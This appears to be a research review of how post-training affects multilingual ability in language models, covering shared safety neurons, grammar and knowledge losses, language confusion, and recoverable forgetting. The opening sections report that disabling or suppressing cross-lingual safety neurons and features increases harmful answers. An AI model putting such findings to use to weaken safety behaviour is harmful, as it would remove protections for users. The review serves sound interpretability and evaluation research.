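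Fewer than 0.3% of neurons were safety neurons in both English and another language. In 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, disabling these shared neurons made harmful answers more common in the other languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons made little difference. Harmful answers tended to be more common in languages that shared fewer safety neurons with English.

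Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked instead in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. High-resource languages shared many safety neurons with one another. Low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource languages and with one another. Strengthening the English safety neurons still reduced harmful answers in several languages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found a moderate overlap between languages in models that process images as well as text, and changing one language's safety neurons again improved safety in others.

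These sets are small partly because of how the researchers searched for them. Liang and colleagues assumed that a sparse set of neurons can control safety, and Zhang and colleagues limited the candidates to 3% from the outset. Zhang and colleagues then discarded more than 90% of those candidates as general language neurons because they also mattered for harmless prompts, but safety behaviour may depend on them too.

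Zhang and colleagues also argue that low-resource languages are less safe because they have fewer safety neurons. Their overlap figures are hard to reconcile with this. On average, about 95% of the neurons that mattered most for harmless English prompts also mattered most for harmful ones, compared with 91% for Bengali. If the two sets are the same size, as the 3% cut-off implies, Bengali should have more safety neurons than English.

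Training neurons other than the safety neurons can also make a model safer. Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, about half a percent of all parameters, on safety data in several languages. On one multilingual test, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 30.2% to 0.2%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it fell to 5.2%. Random neurons helped less in Qwen3 8B, where training them lowered the share from 15.6% to 9.6%, while training the safety neurons lowered it to 1.1%.

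Canale (2026) argues in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that a behaviour doesn't necessarily occupy a fixed number of parameters just because a few parameters have a large effect on it. Canale instead measured the compute needed to correct a behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took almost the same compute at every size, while the compute needed to correct self-reported risky attitudes roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in size. Relative to model size, both corrections took less compute in larger models.

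The choice of which weights to train made a large difference to other abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, safety training that could change every parameter cut the average score on a knowledge test in five languages from 79.0% to 12.9%. Training only the safety neurons left the score at 79.4% and reduced harmful answers more, so the model evidently had room for the new behaviour. The fully trained model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, rather than just forgetting what it knew, since guessing would score about 25% on this four-option test. In Qwen3 8B, the score fell by about five points with full training and about one with targeted training.

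Liang and colleagues improved safety without further training. They used a small number of examples to calculate a correction to the weights of the safety neurons, and limited its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, a correction of rank 4 reduced the share of harmful answers from 28% to about 16%, as did one of rank 512. The model already refused almost all harmful requests in English, so the correction mainly had to extend this behaviour to other languages.

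The 1-billion-parameter model is a poor test of side effects because it already scored close to chance on multilingual knowledge. In Qwen2.5 7B, which is a better test, the correction reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 60 out of 313, while the average knowledge score across languages fell from 49.4% to 49.2%. Some smaller models lost two or three points on knowledge or maths. These results are consistent with the behaviour needing little capacity, at least once a model has learned it in one language. They don't show that safety as a whole is a separate filter on top of an otherwise unchanged model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against that conclusion.

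### Do the same neurons carry language ability?

Safety training could use very little of a model's capacity and still harm a language if it changes neurons that the model uses for that language. Zhang and colleagues' search can't detect this, because it excludes any neuron that is important for harmless text. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), found that the neurons behind safety and helpfulness overlap heavily, and suggested that this might explain the alignment tax. But helpfulness also comes from post-training, so the overlap doesn't show that safety and language ability share neurons.

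Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, tested the connection with language more directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, each a direction in the space of possible states. For each of eight languages, they identified the five features in every layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted the language of the prompt. They measured how closely the two groups of directions aligned, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average alignment in the last third of the layers was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5 7B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma 2 9B.

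Suppressing the features linked to harmful answers in Hindi made all three models safer. However, Llama and Qwen sometimes switched out of Hindi, and only 76% and 79% of their answers, respectively, remained fully fluent. Gemma continued to answer in Hindi, and 95% of its answers remained fluent. In another experiment, replacing safety features for Vietnamese with the corresponding features for Chinese reduced the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points but hardly changed Llama's.

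When Upadhyaya and Sikdar restricted the change to safety features unrelated to language, the output stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by only 12%, compared with 20% without the restriction. In that case, part of the safety gain depended on directions that also encoded language.

This is good evidence that safety and language interfere with each other, but weaker evidence that models lack room for both. Gemma kept the two mostly separate, though it is only slightly larger than the other two models. Models should also have enough directions, since Bafna and colleagues proved that about 30 extra dimensions are enough to keep 7,000 languages distinct. The features also concern which language a model uses, so changing them may affect language consistency more than knowledge of the language.

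Some of the difference between the models may come from the autoencoders. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had also planned to use autoencoders but dropped them because autoencoders trained on the same model found very different features. The experiments also changed a model's internal state during text generation without changing its weights. They show what safety training could disturb, but not how often it does.

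## How much ability in other languages do models lose in post-training?

Chen and Jumelet compared 23 base models with their post-trained versions to find out whether post-training makes models worse in other languages. The models have 0.6 to 35 billion parameters and come from six families: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and TinyAya, which Cohere designed with low-resource languages in mind.

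Their test, MultiBLiMP, has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, though Swahili is not one of them. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other has a wrong inflection, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence and count the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Every language has the same weight in the averages, however many pairs it has.

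### Which languages lose most

The table shows average scores for the largest model in each family. The last column shows the loss as a share of the base models' margin over the 50% that guessing would give.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Loss in points | Loss as a share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
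| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

In percentage points, the languages with the least text lose the least, but the base models are only 15 points above chance there. Chen and Jumelet therefore use a normalised tax, which they calculate for each language:

normalised tax = (base − post-trained) / (base − 0.5)

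In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, English accuracy falls by 3.0 points from 99.2%, so the tax is 3.0 / 49.2, or 6.1%. Hebrew falls by 7.9 points from 92.2%, so the tax is 7.9 / 42.2, or 18.7%.

The formula makes sense if a model either identifies the right sentence or picks at random. A score of 92.2% then means that the model identified the right sentence in 84.4% of the Hebrew pairs and got half of the rest right by chance. After post-training it scored 84.3%, which means that it identified the right sentence in 68.6%. The tax is the proportional fall from 84.4% to 68.6%.

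So low-resource languages lose the most relative to the model's original ability in them, but not in percentage points. Ranking languages by relative loss is more informative because it accounts for how low that ability was to begin with, but it is also less reliable because it divides by a small number.

### Averages that include languages near chance

A small change in score can produce a large normalised tax. In Komi-Zyrian, a language of northern Russia, TinyAya's base model scored 53.1% and its post-trained model 56.2%. That difference of ten sentence pairs out of 320 produces a tax of −100%. Chen and Jumelet leave out languages in which the base model scored 50% or less, then average the tax over the remaining 91 to 93 languages. A single language like Komi-Zyrian therefore lowers a model family's average by more than a percentage point.

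By this average, TinyAya has the lowest tax of the six largest models, at 1.4%, and Gemma 4 31B has the highest, at 30.9%. But TinyAya loses 4.4 points in the seven best-resourced languages, where its base model scores far above chance. That is 9% of its above-chance accuracy and the second-largest loss of the six. Its low average comes mostly from languages with little text, where it loses 0.3 points.

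A steadier measure is the average loss over all languages divided by the average above-chance accuracy. This gives about 8% for TinyAya, 27% for Gemma 4 and 3% for Qwen 3.5, which now has the lowest loss. The families still differ, but by a factor of about nine instead of 22.

### Model size and model family

Chen and Jumelet examine model size most closely in Gemma 3. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the tax fell from 23.4% to 7.1% in the best-resourced languages, from 33.6% to 9.3% in the second tier, and from 36.9% to 16.1% in the third. In the lowest tier, it fell from 35.9% at 1 billion parameters to 12.0% at 12 billion, then rose to 20.6% at 27 billion.

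That last rise may be noise. The tax rose in only 11 of the 24 languages compared, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +27.3 points. The figure at 27 billion is more stable. It stayed between 17% and 21% as the researchers removed up to half the languages, starting with those with the fewest sentence pairs. But its confidence interval overlaps with the third tier's, so even at this size it isn't certain that the lowest tier loses most.

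Results are less consistent in other families. The next table shows the average loss for every model, first with each sentence on its own and then with a short cue before it in the same language, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German. A negative number means the post-trained model did better. Sizes are total parameters, except for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which are listed by their effective parameter counts, which are lower than their totals. The models with 26, 30 and 35 billion parameters use 3 to 4 billion of them for each token.

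| Family | Billions of parameters | Loss in points, no cue | Loss in points, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 9.4, 7.0, 5.6, 4.7 | 9.0, 7.6, 5.0, 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 8.6, 8.0, 9.4, 9.5 | 8.9, 7.8, 10.5, 10.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 4.7, 4.3, 1.7 | 4.7, 4.0, 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30 | 2.8, 2.6, 1.9, −6.0, −0.3, 2.2 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 2.1, 2.6, 2.2 |
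| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 35 | 0.5, 1.3, −0.6, −2.1, 1.0 | 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 0.6 |
| TinyAya | 3.35 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Without a cue, four Qwen models seem to improve in post-training. The largest gain, six points in Qwen 3 8B, is probably an artefact, because the base model evidently does badly when a sentence appears without any context. It scored 72.2% without a cue, below even the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and 81.9% with one. With the cue, all 23 models lose accuracy in post-training.

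Chen and Jumelet argue that native-language cues bring out grammatical knowledge that post-trained models otherwise express only weakly. The cues helped most in languages with little text, raising the post-trained models' accuracy in the lowest tier by about two points. But they helped base models about as much overall, so the largest models still lose an average of 3.4 points in post-training.

The cue makes the effect of model size clearer. Losses now shrink steadily as models get larger in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5, as we would expect if smaller models were short of capacity. Losses show no clear trend in Qwen 3, and are larger in the two biggest Gemma 4 models than in the two smallest.

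Lack of capacity can't explain the differences between families. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters loses almost six times as many points as Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion. The families also lose ability in different languages. When languages are ranked by loss, the average agreement between two families is only 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Noise from small test sets explains some of the disagreement, but differences in training probably contribute too. The developers haven't disclosed their post-training recipes, so the study can't determine which differences matter.

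### Pairs lost and pairs gained

An average can hide larger changes, because a model may forget some things and get better at others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the answer goes from right to wrong, and as gained if it goes from wrong to right. They argue that gains can't make up for forgetting, since remembering one president doesn't help a user who asks about another.

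Chen and Jumelet counted their sentence pairs in the same way. Gemma 4 31B got 78.2% of pairs right both before and after post-training, and 4.5% wrong both times. It got 14.5% right only before post-training (losses) and 2.9% right only after (gains). The net loss of 11.6 points is larger than the 9.5 in the table because this count weights every pair equally, so languages with more pairs count for more. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, by a factor ranging from 1.4 in Qwen 3.5 to 5 in Gemma 4.

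Some of these changes are luck, since a model may guess right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many losses come from luck with the formula

losses from luck = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where a is accuracy before training, a′ is accuracy after it and k is the number of options. The first part estimates the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before training. The second is the share it got wrong afterwards. For Gemma 4, a is 92.7%, a′ is 81.1% and k is 2, so luck accounts for 7.3% × 18.9%, or 1.4% of all pairs. Subtracting this leaves a loss of 13.1% and a gain of 1.5%.

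The formula probably underestimates luck, because it assumes that pairs the model guessed on are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards. If the model guessed again on the same pairs, half of its lucky answers, which make up 7.3% of all pairs, would become mistakes. That 3.7% would be enough to explain all the gains but only a quarter of the losses. Most of the losses in Gemma 4 are therefore real changes in the model's preferences.

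Models mostly lost pairs on which the base model had only a weak preference. The base model's median probability for the grammatical sentence was about 3,000 times that for the ungrammatical one on pairs that Gemma 4 kept, and about 150 times on pairs it lost. Models also lost rare forms more often. Of the pairs it had solved, Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of those that tested the dual (a form some languages use for exactly two things), 21.5% of those that tested the plural, and 11.7% of those that tested the third person.

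This count also gives a way to compare languages without dividing by above-chance accuracy. Gemma 4 lost 8.0% of the pairs its base model solved in the best-resourced languages and 25.4% in the languages with the least text. Base models tend to have weaker preferences on low-resource pairs, so Chen and Jumelet compared pairs on which the base model's preference was equally strong. In every family, the odds of losing a pair were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest-resource tier as in the highest.

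This is the study's best evidence that post-training does more damage in low-resource languages. It doesn't completely rule out luck, because a strong preference is a less reliable sign of knowledge in those languages. In a tenth of the lowest-tier pairs, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model rated the ungrammatical sentence at least about 150 times as probable as the grammatical one, so some of its strong preferences for the grammatical sentence are probably luck too.

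### What models know but can't state

The researchers also asked each model directly which of the two sentences was grammatical, telling it to answer only 1 or 2. They define the inarticulate gap as a post-trained model's accuracy on the probability test minus its accuracy on this question. A positive gap means the model's probabilities reflect grammatical knowledge that it can't state when asked.

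Among the largest models, the gap was 21.9 points in Llama 3 and 19.8 in TinyAya. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 22.8 to 3.8 points in the best-resourced languages but rose from 3.5 to 4.7 in the lowest tier. Models that barely beat chance on the probability test have little hidden knowledge.

Post-training doesn't seem to create this gap. Gemma 3 base models had a larger gap in the best-resourced languages, at 47.3 points with 1 billion parameters and 7.0 with 27 billion. Across model families, languages with a large gap in the base model also tended to have a large gap after post-training. In four of the six families, the languages that lost the most in post-training tended to have smaller gaps.

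Gemma 4 31B is the exception. Its gap is −6.2 points, meaning it does better when asked directly than when judged by its probabilities, which affects how we should interpret its large alignment tax. The next table uses Chen and Jumelet's figures to compare losses on the two tests for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. These are the only families whose largest base models answered the direct question correctly more than 80% of the time, so their results depend less on post-training teaching the models how to answer.

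| Text in Common Crawl | Gemma 4 31B, probability test | Gemma 4 31B, direct question | Qwen 3.5 35B, probability test | Qwen 3.5 35B, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 10.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 11.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 million or fewer | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

When asked directly, the post-trained Gemma 4 model does as well as its base model in the 45 languages with the most text. Its losses of 7 to 11 points on the probability test in those languages are therefore weak evidence that it lost its ability in their grammar. On the same test, it now assigns a higher probability to "the points system act as a guide" than to the correct version with "acts", but it seems unlikely that a model of this size lost English subject-verb agreement.

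Scores on the direct question fall by three to four points after post-training in the 56 languages with less text. Qwen 3.5 also loses most in the lowest tier. The true losses could be somewhat larger, because post-training usually makes models better at following instructions, which could hide a loss of grammatical knowledge.

A difference in format may explain part of the loss on the probability test. Base models received each sentence as plain text, while post-trained models received it inside a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Chen and Jumelet wanted to test every model in its usual format, but as a result the comparison changes both the format and the weights. Testing the post-trained models on plain text as well would show how much of the loss comes from the template.

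### Limits of a grammar test

MultiBLiMP tests only the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects, so a model could lose vocabulary, fluency or knowledge without scoring lower. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the test as fairly simple, since Goldfish models, which are single-language models with 125 million parameters, average 95.8% across European languages.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that the small Goldfish models scored highest in Welsh, Icelandic and Wolof, in a comparison that included models with up to 70 billion parameters. The Goldfish model scored 97.0% in Wolof. On Chen and Jumelet's probability test, Gemma 4 31B scored 89.5% before post-training and 81.3% after.

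A Goldfish model is 0.4% of the size of Gemma 4 31B, so learning agreement in one language takes very little capacity. A larger model could still run short of capacity, because it shares its parameters among many languages and everything else it has learned. But if it loses several points on such a small skill, overwriting or a change in how it expresses the skill is at least as plausible an explanation as a lack of capacity.

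Chen and Jumelet also had to use the amount of text in Common Crawl to estimate how much of each language the models saw, because the developers haven't released their training data. The lowest tier is also unusual. It includes Gothic, Hittite and other languages that nobody speaks today, and some of its languages have very few sentence pairs, such as Tupinambá with nine and Warlpiri with twelve.

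### Facts and reasoning

Losses are smaller and less consistent on knowledge tests. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on known instruction data, which avoids relying on undisclosed recipes. They tested the models on Global MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 42 languages. After training on a Tulu dataset, scores rose from 43.1% to 44.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.4% to 39.1% for Mistral 7B and from 32.6% to 35.9% for Gemma 2 2B. Scores also rose on a harder test in 29 languages.

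So instruction tuning doesn't necessarily lower average knowledge scores across languages, even with Tulu, which Djuhera and colleagues found to be 95% English. But the models did become overconfident. In Gemma 2 2B, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy on Global MMLU rose from 5 points to 19 after training on Tulu, and to 32 after training on another dataset. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, so a test of accuracy alone wouldn't show the change.

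Developers' own post-trained models give a similar picture with one large exception. *INCLUDE* (2024) uses questions from local exams in 44 languages, many of which require knowledge of a region's history, culture or laws. These are the scores with instructions in the language of the question:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.3% | 43.6% |
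| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.5% | 38.7% |

The paper suggests that mostly English post-training may have weakened Gemma's ability in other languages. The other three models changed little or improved, so English data alone is unlikely to be the reason. Part of the drop may come from the test format, which put five worked examples before each question. *MILU* (2024), a test of knowledge in Indian languages, also found that post-trained models did worse than base models when a question followed worked examples. It attributes this mainly to post-training preparing models for a different task, conversation, and less to the change of language.

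An earlier study, *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found losses that are harder to attribute to format, because every model was given a worked example and had to choose one of the listed answers. The questions tested facts, such as which part of Egypt Alexandria is in, and common sense, such as why someone would pack an item in bubble wrap. Scores are scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is ChatGPT's score in English in 2023. The table shows how the scores changed after post-training.

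| Post-trained model | Base model | Post-training data | Facts: English / Chinese / eight others | Common sense: English / Chinese / eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama | No Chinese | −2.0 / −3.0 / +3.1 | +25.5 / +6.7 / +9.2 |
| BayLing | Llama | Includes Chinese | −13.7 / +2.1 / −9.7 | +25.2 / +22.4 / +8.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | No Chinese | −10.9 / −15.1 / −6.6 | −4.0 / −19.0 / −10.2 |
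| Vicuna 1.5 | Llama 2 | Includes Chinese | −7.9 / −11.1 / −2.3 | +12.5 / +8.2 / +10.2 |

Factual scores mostly fell, while common sense improved in three of the four models. Facts may be easier to lose because a model may have seen a particular fact only a few times, whereas common sense appears in all kinds of text. In all four models, the change in English scores was worse than the average change in the eight other languages. English scores had more room to fall, since the Llama 2 base model scored 92 on facts in English and 56 in the other languages.

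Gao and colleagues conclude that multilingual instruction tuning damages factual knowledge less than English-only tuning does. Of the multilingually tuned models, Vicuna lost less than Llama 2 Chat, but BayLing lost more than Alpaca in every language except Chinese. Vicuna's advantage could have other causes, such as the RLHF and safety training that Llama 2 Chat went through and Vicuna did not. The tests were also small, with at most 380 factual questions per language.

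Post-training can also raise factual scores in low-resource languages. *PolyFact* (2026) compares ways of training a model to recall the same facts in different languages. On one knowledge test, supervised training raised OLMo-2 7B's score from 75.6 to 77.9 in English and from 34.1 to 37.9 in Swahili. Its Bengali score hardly changed, rising only from 26.1 to 26.7. Another method lowered the English score to 71.9 but raised the Swahili score to 39.2. This training targeted factual recall, so the results don't show how ordinary assistant training affects these languages.

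A low score after post-training is evidence of a loss only if the base model did better. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned for decision tasks, found that Qwen3.8 was already 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English before fine-tuning. Gemma 4's gap was 3.9 points before fine-tuning and stayed at around 4 in every fine-tuned version. Most of the disadvantage in Tamil therefore came from pretraining. Fine-tuning on several languages narrowed the gap in the Qwen models but didn't close it.

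How much models forget also depends on the kind of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues applied their question-by-question method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the highest rates for culture and general knowledge. It also produced many gains in maths. Larger models forgot less. Training base models to reason step by step had a similar effect, but with larger gains in maths and logic and a large loss of cultural knowledge.

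They note that the models may still have some of the knowledge they seem to have forgotten, but fail to express it. For example, some models trained for programming put their answers inside computer code, where the scoring software could miss them. The results also aren't broken down by language. An average like the one Huang and colleagues found could stay stable even if a model lost facts in one language and gained facts in another.

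## Is the lost ability erased or only harder to reach?

If a post-trained model fails a question in Swahili but answers it when the prompt is changed, the weights must still hold the answer, because changing a prompt doesn't alter them. Post-training therefore can't have displaced the answer for lack of room. Brief retraining can be a similar test. A failed attempt at recovery is less conclusive, because the knowledge may be gone, through competition or overwriting, or nobody may have found the right prompt.

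### Fine-tuning changes which task a model infers

A prompt rarely specifies a task completely. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) that the base version of Cohere's Command R often translates non-English instructions instead of carrying them out.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, first posted in 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan propose that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for and applies the matching ability. On their account, fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, so the model applies the wrong ability to other prompts even though it still has the right one.

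On this account, fine-tuning should reduce performance least on prompts that look unlike the fine-tuning data. Since most of that data is in English, Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages. This partly restored an ability that instruction tuning had suppressed, learning a task from examples in the prompt.

The result fits masking well, but it doesn't obviously explain losses in low-resource languages. A Swahili question differs from English training data, so the model's ability to answer it should be partly protected. The account works better if the model also infers which language to answer in, because mostly English training could teach it to answer in English regardless of the question's language.

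### Reaching facts through another language

Changing the language in which a model reasons can help it recall facts it misses when answering directly. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this on general facts in 13 languages. Direct answers were right 55% of the time. Reasoning first in the language of the question added 7 percentage points. Having the model consider where the fact came from, and then reason in a language it chose, added 16 points with about the same amount of computation.

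Models also tried each question 13 times. At least one attempt was right for 86% of questions when the attempts used different languages, and for 76% when they all used the language of the question. The 76% figure controls for lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. But a user can't tell which attempt is right, and a majority vote across the languages was right for only 72% of questions.

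Facts about a particular place may be easier to reach in the local language. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1% of questions about Korea correctly in Korean but only 67.6% when they were translated into English. Telling it to think in Korean and answer in English raised the English score to 69.3%, which closed only 1.7 points of the 10.5-point gap. Machine translation errors may account for some of that gap.

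Neither study compared post-trained models with their base models, so the facts may already have been hard to reach before post-training. Large models often store facts that they can't readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models reproduced 95–98% of 2,150 facts when given the Wikipedia passage preceding the answer. When asked about the facts directly, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

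The scoring widens that gap because it counts a fact as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, including two that reverse the fact. Even so, much of this knowledge was accessible, since reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

### Recovery after brief retraining

Experiments with invented facts come closer to testing whether training itself hid the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, a model learned facts about 100,000 invented people, then seemed to forget them when it was trained on 20,000 others. At the end of that training, one pass through half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half to 96%, compared with about 20% without retraining. The researchers call this recoverable loss spurious forgetting.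 Their test is convincing because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model could not have inferred the remaining answers from the ones it was retrained on.

Palit and colleagues found a mechanism that can hide many facts at once. Before a model picks an answer, it gives every possible next token a score. For each old question, they split the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

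z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

Here z(t) is the set of scores after t steps. The common part, c, is the average change over all old questions of the same type, such as questions about hometowns. The rest of the change, v, is specific to each fact. When the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, c shifted the scores for every old question towards that part, and recall collapsed. Subtracting c removed the collapse, leaving only a slow decline that came from v.

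They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed while the model had still learned almost none of the new ones, and later recovered by itself. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. But removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The model therefore still stored much of the knowledge it seemed to have permanently lost.

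Post-training on mostly English answers also uses mainly one part of the vocabulary. A similar shift might push models towards English whatever the prompt's language, though Palit and colleagues didn't test this.

### Answering in the wrong language

Language confusion occurs when a model uses the wrong language for a whole answer, a line or a single word. Marchisio and colleagues measured it in 15 languages, counting an answer as consistent only if every line was in the right language. In a comparison covering Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, consistency fell from 98.5% in the base model to 6.0% after post-training for Llama 2 70B, and from 94.7% to 12.1% for Llama 3 70B. Command R's consistency rose from 85.9% to 99.6%.

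Model size can't explain a collapse this large. Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as Llama 3 70B, but its post-trained version averaged 99.0% consistency across all 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3. Korean rose from 0% with Llama 3 to 100% with Llama 3.1.

The researchers fine-tuned Command R's base model themselves to isolate the effect of the tuning data. The last column below covers only languages with non-Latin scripts and leaves out answers that failed the first test.

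| Version of Command R's base model | Every line in the right language | No stray English words |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| No further training, five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Instruction tuning, 10% in other languages | 98.3% | 95.5% |
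| The same, plus preference tuning with 50% in other languages | 98.9% | 93.4% |

English-only tuning made whole lines in the wrong language more common, but including a small share of other languages in the tuning data was enough to prevent this. Stray English words became more common with every kind of tuning. None of the five worked examples was in the language being tested, so they could clarify the task but not teach the language.

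English-only tuning seems to have changed the model's default language more than its ability to write in others. When prompts in English named the language of the answer, the model tuned on English instructions complied 78.3% of the time and the one tuned on multilingual instructions 78.2%. However, Llama 3 70B complied with such requests only 30.3% of the time. These scores don't measure quality, so a clumsy or irrelevant answer passes if it is in the right language.

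Language confusion had become rarer in leading models by 2025 but hadn't disappeared. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had commercial models translate into languages with non-Latin scripts. Unwanted Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 5.07% of Qwen3 235B's.

The researchers also found that, at points where Qwen3 8B might switch language, a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time. Blocking tokens from unwanted scripts reduced the share of answers with Latin-script errors from 4.4% to 0.4% in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without changing its weights. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces the switches to neurons in the last layers and reports that editing those neurons reduced language confusion while preserving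 general ability.

Automatic scoring can make knowledge look lost when a model has only answered in the wrong language. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave 58% of its answers in Hindi script, and its apparent error rate rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. But its Hindi-script answers were still correct for 120 of 148 questions that it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. Counting those 120 as correct reduces the error rate to 47.0%, so most of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

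*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar problem when models were trained on English data alone to forget selected material. Qwen2 then answered mostly in Chinese. Its answers no longer matched the reference answers in other languages, so it seemed to have forgotten more than it had. Llama 2 didn't switch languages.

### Finding a fact and putting it into words

A model may also retrieve the right concept but fail to express it in the right language. To test for this, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, had two 8-billion-parameter models translate single words between 108 pairs of languages. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's internal state into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last. They counted a translation failure when those words expressed the right concept in any language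 other than the source, but the final answer was wrong.

Translation failures made up 59% of all errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Aya 23 8B. From Spanish into Marathi, they made up 91% of Llama's errors. Masking could explain these failures, but Llama may also have recognised a Spanish word, such as the one for "cat", without ever having learned the Marathi equivalent. In that case, no prompt could recover it.

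When models had to recall facts rather than translate, fewer of their errors came from failing to express an answer they had already found. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama 3.2 3B in six well-resourced languages. The right English answer appeared in the middle layers in only 21.7% of the model's errors. This difference makes sense because a translation prompt already contains the concept, while a factual question requires the model to find it.

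Lu and colleagues then tested whether the model could output more of the answers it had found internally. They took the average difference between its internal states during translation and during factual recall, and added this to its state as it answered. When the model had found the English answer, it now answered correctly in the target language 68% of the time, up from 40%. A second adjustment, derived from worked examples, helped it find the English answer. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by 19 points on average. So the model may still store a fact even when the right answer doesn't appear in its middle layers.

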